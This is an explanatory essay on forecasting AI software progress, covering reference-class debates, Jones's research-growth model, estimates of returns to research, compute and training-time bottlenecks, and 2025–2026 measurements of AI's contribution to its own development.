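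For Yudkowsky, Moore's law is a trend of this kind. Chips improved at the rate they did because human engineers worked on them at human speed. He imagined engineers whose minds ran a million times faster, so that a year of thought took 31 seconds, and asked whether anyone would still expect the next generation of chips to take them eighteen months. The rates in all three reference classes also come from research by people. Estimating how much faster AI researchers would make progress requires models of feedback, but the critique is already a reason to distrust an unadjusted trend.

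The critique can also favour slower progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, much of the past gain in training efficiency depended on growing compute. A forecaster who extended the trend to a period of fixed hardware would make the same mistake as the economists and overestimate progress.

Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view seemed to find a different class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic revolutions, and someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Critics call this "reference class tennis" because each side answers one class with another and neither can settle the argument. Yudkowsky took the variety as a sign that AGI is too different from the old cases. He pointed out that the experiments on the outside view concerned shopping and software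 projects much like earlier ones. He also thought Hanson's doubling time was far too precise for the evidence.

Christiano's argument that progress is smooth in crowded fields faces a similar difficulty. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Whether the airplane came from a crowded field therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field. A defender of smooth progress can answer that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields, because there is less averaging, and that one should count the failed attempts along with the famous success. That answer makes the definition less arbitrary, but the forecaster still has to decide how broad a field AGI will matter to.

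Hanson's best reply is that explanations are at least as easy to invent as reference classes. Anybody can make up a quantity that no one can measure, such as the difficulty of designing chips. He would trust a concept about the distant future only after it had proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions. He still preferred to argue about causes, because people can test a proposed cause against evidence, whereas he saw no way to settle a dispute between two classes.

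Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about what a model may leave out. Hanson pictured a future economy full of copied human minds, with no allowance for larger or better-designed ones. He told Yudkowsky that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible, and that every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought these omissions all pushed the forecast towards slower growth.

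Yudkowsky also objected to treating the very different curves in the historical record as random draws. Exponentially more computing gives a chess program only a steady gain in rating, for instance, while human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each new advance in intelligence. He argued that a good causal model should reproduce every curve, since they are all true at once. Partial pooling does treat class averages as random draws, but the randomness can represent the forecaster's ignorance of the causes. The method becomes less appealing as people learn which causes are at work.

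The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which ran from 2008 to 2011 with later additions, included predictions about the years before AGI, and some of these can now be judged. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising. Language models did not need it. Hanson did better on hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as clever as a human's, and he expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, but much of the progress since then has depended on enormous growth in compute. Hanson also expected AI designs to become more alike and improvements to spread easily between projects, and the wide use of the Transformer fits both predictions.

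It is harder to judge who was right about insight. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations and only a few large ones, while Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough. Two changes supplied most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues counted, which looks more like Yudkowsky's view, but the gains from better training text came from trying many filters, which looks more like Hanson's. One detailed review of the predictions slightly favored Hanson, while another reader who revisited the debate thought Yudkowsky did better. Several verdicts remain in dispute, partly because the original statements were vague.

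If Hanson's record is the better one, that supports using measured trends to forecast the approach to AGI. That support is much weaker for the period afterwards, because the Lucas critique applies when the researchers themselves change. In *AI Architecture*, written after large language models had appeared, Hanson still called past records the best basis for forecasts. He judged recent advances to be within the usual range of frequency and lumpiness, and thought an economy dominated by AI was a long way off because AI received only a small share of world income. A commenter objected that AI could do nearly all physical work and still receive a small share if it were cheap. Hanson also suggested scoring each new AI design by how improbable it would have seemed in advance, which could help replace guesses about lumpiness with measurements.

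### Features that make cases alike

Forecasters could avoid some disputes over reference classes by agreeing on the relevant features before they look up any rates. A feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, as the price of a house varies with its number of bathrooms. For algorithms, the age of the field is probably relevant. SAT solvers made their most dramatic gains around 1996, and the rate for the median algorithm family averages such bursts with decades of little change. The record of neural-network training begins at a breakthrough, so it is a closer match for a new AGI algorithm, unless people have already spent years improving close predecessors.

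Distance from the theoretical limit matters because an algorithm at its limit can't improve, and 64% of the families in Liu's study had reached theirs. Nobody has proved a limit for general intelligence, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AGI that filled a building with computers would have a very large gap in power use to close. Part of that gap would come from the hardware, and a better algorithm couldn't remove that part.

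Differences in research effort make yearly rates misleading. A textbook problem may have had a few part-time researchers, while companies have spent billions on neural networks and would probably spend more on a working AGI. Comparing progress per researcher would be fairer. For computer chips, that measure fell steeply even as density kept doubling on schedule.

Developers can find small gains more easily when tests take little compute. The makers of integer-programming solvers can try a trick on thousands of problems, but a change to a large language model may need a large training run, since some benefits don't appear in small models. Byrnes expects an AGI that needs little compute to train, which would make it more like a solver. If each test of an AGI instead took a month in a building full of computers, its algorithm could improve more slowly than either solvers or language models.

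The last feature is tolerance of approximate answers. Neural networks can use much less compute if they give up a little accuracy, and an AGI could do the same on most tasks, while most algorithms in the census have to be exactly right. The advantage is smaller where an almost correct answer is worthless, as in a mathematical proof. Only about 20% of the textbook problems that Li and colleagues studied had benefited from approximation.

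The first AGI algorithm looks more like neural-network training than like the median algorithm family in age, effort and tolerance of error, which is a reason to lean towards the higher rate. But anyone who has already seen the rates can pick features that favour the answer they want, just as they can with reference classes. As a partial check, someone could use the dates in the Algorithm Wiki and Liu's lower bounds to test whether young families far from their limits improved faster than the rest.

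## What changes when AI does the research

People did the research behind every past record of progress. Once the first AGI algorithm exists, AI could do much of the research, and the amount done could change far more in a year than it ever has. A forecaster can still use an old record by separating the amount of research from the improvement each unit of research produced. The improvement per unit may carry over even if the amount of research is very different.

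The complexity of a fifty-year-old algorithm family improved about once every 35 years. Suppose AI multiplied the research on such a family by 100. Ideas would come less than 100 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If ideas came 16 times as fast, the wait between improvements would fall to just over two years, but progress would be just as concentrated in separate jumps.

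### A model of research and growth

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 for how research raises the productivity of an economy. Applied to software, it is

S' = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency, S' is how fast it rises, R is research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research works in parallel. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and with λ = 0.6 they make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing by S to get the growth rate:

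S'/S = a·R^λ·S^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the amount of research stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last. A fixed team of human researchers would therefore progress more and more slowly.

Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed set of computers. When its software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many copies can run, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is therefore above 1 when progress speeds up and below 1 when it slows down. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress of this kind.

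When β = 0.5, a small difference in λ can determine whether doublings speed up or slow down. With λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each takes 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.6 months in the first case and 6.4 months in the second.

| Total gain in efficiency | Time with r = 1.2 | Time with r = 0.8 |
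|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 26 months | 35 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| 1 million times | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| Unlimited | 7.5 years | Never |

In the faster case, efficiency would in theory become infinite after seven and a half years, because the doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. Physical limits would take effect before then. But an r above 1 does not have to mean that efficiency takes off within weeks. An observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart for the first two years.

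How strongly progress accelerates also depends on λ, not just r. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so a low λ weakens the acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with r = 3 that in effect sets λ to 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and all the doublings together take less than three months. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, they take almost five months.

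### A sudden jump in research

In the table, research input starts at its old level and grows with efficiency. In practice, it might jump when AI first becomes able to do the research, because training a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated that the compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years.

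The jump could also be small. The first system able to do the research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people.

If research input jumps by a factor of J, the growth rate is multiplied by J^λ. A hundredfold jump would shorten the six-month doubling time to about 12 days with λ = 0.6 and to 29 days with λ = 0.4. With r = 1.2, efficiency would then grow without bound in less than six months. But even with r = 0.8, where every doubling takes longer than the last, software would become a thousand times more efficient in about 13 months. Without a jump, the same gain would take 3.7 years even with r = 1.2. In the first year, the size of the jump can therefore matter more than whether r is above 1.

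### Whether moderate improvements are enough

The model can be used to test the claim that moderate improvements, like those in the matrix-multiplication video, would be enough for an intelligence explosion. At n = 10,000, Strassen's method is at most about six times as efficient as the standard method. If an insight made an AGI algorithm six times as efficient, six times as many copies could do research, but the remaining ideas would also be harder to find. The growth rate would be multiplied by 6^(λ−β), making it 20% higher if r = 1.2 and 16% lower if r = 0.8.

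The video's trajectory, from a decade to a second, is about 28 doublings. After a gain of that size, progress would be seven times as fast in one case and one-seventh as fast in the other. The same history is compatible with either an explosion or stagnation, so the claim is wrong without the assumption that r is above 1.

One could defend the claim by arguing that a major insight opens up new ideas instead of using up the easy ones. In that case, the sixfold gain would multiply the growth rate by 6^λ, or 2 to 3 for the two values of λ. An explosion would still require a series of such insights, each taking less time to arrive than the one before.

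A moderate improvement matters most when people still do part of the research. If AI supplies a share s of the research input, doubling its efficiency less than doubles the total, and progress accelerates only if s is greater than 1/r. With r = 1.2, AI has to supply 83% of the input. If it supplies half when somebody finds an improvement as large as Strassen's, its share rises to 86%, which is just enough. If it supplies 1%, the same improvement raises its share to about 6%, and little changes.

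An AI system has already improved on Strassen in a small way. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test variations of a program. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where using Strassen's trick twice takes 49. Applying the new method repeatedly to matrices with n = 10,000 would take about 13% less work than Strassen's, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

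Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this limit with a simple formula. If training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start out equal and AI can improve only A₂, overall efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at that task. The team expects such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that uses half of a chip's peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2 from better use of the chip.

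### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency has doubled four times while research input has doubled twice, r is 2. This works only if both have grown exponentially for a long time, so *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) also fits versions of Jones's formula with random shocks.

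| Domain | Measure of research input | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| The chess program Stockfish | Tests run per day | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
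| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The last four ranges are 90% intervals. SAT is the only domain whose interval lies entirely above 1.

Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily records of how many tests its developers ran. The fitted exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, are close to the slower of the two cases above and give r of about 0.8. Dividing the growth rates instead gives r = 2.4, so this simpler method can put r on the wrong side of 1. Even with these data, a model in which research had no effect on progress did only slightly worse on data left out of the fit.

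For US productivity, the evidence that research matters is even weaker. Research and productivity rose together so closely that 66 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero. The small standard error in the table comes from assuming that λ is positive.

The other four domains have only an average rate of progress. The team began with a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using that single rate and the number of authors over time. The results are sensitive to both. For SAT, the team assumed that algorithms doubled in speed every two years, because hardware traditionally doubles in speed that often and Fichte and colleagues had found algorithms at least as important. If the team had instead used the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues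 measured over twenty years, the doubling time would be 4.6 years and the simple estimate of r would fall from 4.2 to 1.8.

The estimates of r don't follow the order of the three reference classes. The economy as a whole, which is the closest we have to a measurement for the widest class, has by far the lowest r. But neural networks, which improved fastest per year, have a lower r than SAT solvers. The efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months while the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, whereas the number of SAT authors took over eight years to double. Much of the speed of neural networks therefore seems to come from the growth of the field, and a forecaster who applies only their yearly rate to AGI would attribute to the algorithms gains that came from adding researchers.

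But counting authors may exaggerate that growth, because a narrow measure of a new field starts near zero and rises quickly even if many of the newcomers were already doing related work. A broader measure would grow more slowly and give a higher r.

Forethought also estimates r for algorithms in general. The median family in Sherry and Thompson's census improved by 28% a year for an input size of one billion, and American employment in programming grew by roughly 7% a year, so r is about 4. Forethought warns that this estimate should be treated with great caution. It is particularly sensitive to the choice of input size. At one million, the median rate of 15% gives an r of about 2, and at one thousand the rate of 6% gives 0.9. The census can therefore be used to argue either that progress would accelerate or that it would not.

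For computer hardware, Forethought gives an r of about 7, based on research spending. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times. So r can be above 1 even when output per researcher falls.

Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. To get this range, it raises estimates like the one for image recognition by perhaps a factor of 2 for improvements made after training, and by perhaps another factor of 2 for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Neither adjustment is based on a measured r. The adjustment for new abilities could also count some gains twice, since a method that gives a model new abilities often lets a smaller model match an older, larger one.

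### Limited compute for experiments

The records behind these estimates come from decades when researchers also had more computing power every year. If they needed that extra computing power to test their ideas, a million AI researchers on fixed hardware might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. For this reason, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Epoch AI made the objection more precise with a formula that economists use for production. With labour and compute equally important at the start, it is

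Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, L is the thinking done by researchers and K is the compute for experiments, all set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited researchers.

| ρ | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
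| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. A ceiling on the pace of research rules out endless acceleration, but if the ceiling is high, efficiency can still rise very quickly for a year. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months, β is 0.5, and research has reached a ceiling of six times today's pace. The first doubling then takes a month, and each later doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. A 32-fold gain in efficiency takes about 11 months, and a thousandfold gain takes six years. With a ceiling of 32 times today's pace, the same gains take about two months and 14 months.

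Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, answered the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He notes that economists usually measure ρ when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about 2, but AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, ρ tends to be closer to zero because firms reorganize to use whatever has become abundant, and fast AI researchers might reorganize in days. He also finds a ceiling of 6 implausible because careful planning and early stopping could save so much on experiments.

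Davidson also replies that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. When training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability. A critic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these doesn't rise. Davidson answers that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet progress didn't slow.

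The size of the disagreement is easiest to see at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Under some standard assumptions, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research output responds to it. In one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is compute and the number of experiments doesn't grow, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The effective r is then a third of the measured one, so Forethought's range of 1 to 4 becomes 0.3 to 1.3. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, both inputs grow together and the full r applies.

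The evidence supports the critic here, since small experiments can miss improvements that depend on scale. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because their compute kept growing. Researchers with fixed hardware would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on it, as academic groups already do.

If the first AGI algorithm improves mainly through insight, limited compute will slow it much less than if it improves through trial and error. Strassen found his method for multiplying matrices without a computer, and anyone can check it by hand, so more thinking alone could produce more ideas like it. Choosing a filter for training text, however, requires training models on the filtered text.

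A commenter on Davidson's article pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the formula assumes labour and compute happen to be in balance today. If the world had only one, slow AI researcher, the same reasoning would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make research only a few times faster. Also, since 2012, experimental compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by three or four. If labour and compute were poor substitutes for each other, extra compute should by now be adding little to progress.

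Nobody has measured ρ well for AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the result was inconclusive. Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would matter little until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

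### The time needed for training

Large training runs take months. If every generation of AI has to finish training before it can build the next, a two-month run allows at most six generations a year, however quickly the AI researchers think.

Forethought replies that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. After a 30-fold gain, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much compute. If they repeated this for every generation, all the runs after the 20-day one would take ten days in total. Shortening the runs this way uses up about a third of the progress, measured in doublings, and each cut requires another 30-fold gain. The reply therefore works only if the research itself is going quickly, and it doesn't help if improvements come in small steps that each need a new model.

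Developers can also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools or a short period of extra training. Training runs could become shorter too, because a company that expected its model to be obsolete in a month would accept a worse model to finish sooner. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. The delay still matters because it could give people a year to react instead of a few weeks.

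### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

AI now does enough research for its contribution to be worth measuring. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether it was already enough to make progress accelerate without more people or compute. Their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

where u is the proportional increase in research input from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The 6.5 is how many points the index rises when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The team assumed that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

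They set r to 1, because efficiency, staff and chips had all grown about threefold a year. The threshold for u is then 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. To estimate u, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no boost at the time of the first model, and took the boost at the time of the second from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

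The answer is less certain than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. With the same survey figure, the condition holds once r exceeds about 1.8, which is within Forethought's range even for fixed hardware. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's reviewer guessed, instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and progress could already sustain its own acceleration.

But the fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the staff's own impression, and speeding up people's work speeds up research as a whole by less, because much of research is running experiments. In a survey by METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, r would have to be above 3.5. People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them slower.

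Other evidence also suggests that AI's contribution is growing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The company also compared its models' choices with those of human researchers. A model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the boost per point is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the current boost.

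The most direct test of the kind of progress AI makes is a METR experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches. On this task, λ soon became much lower, or β much higher, for AI effort than for human effort, so an r estimated from human research would have overestimated the agents' progress. A single task at one point in 2026 can't show whether better models will find the harder improvements.
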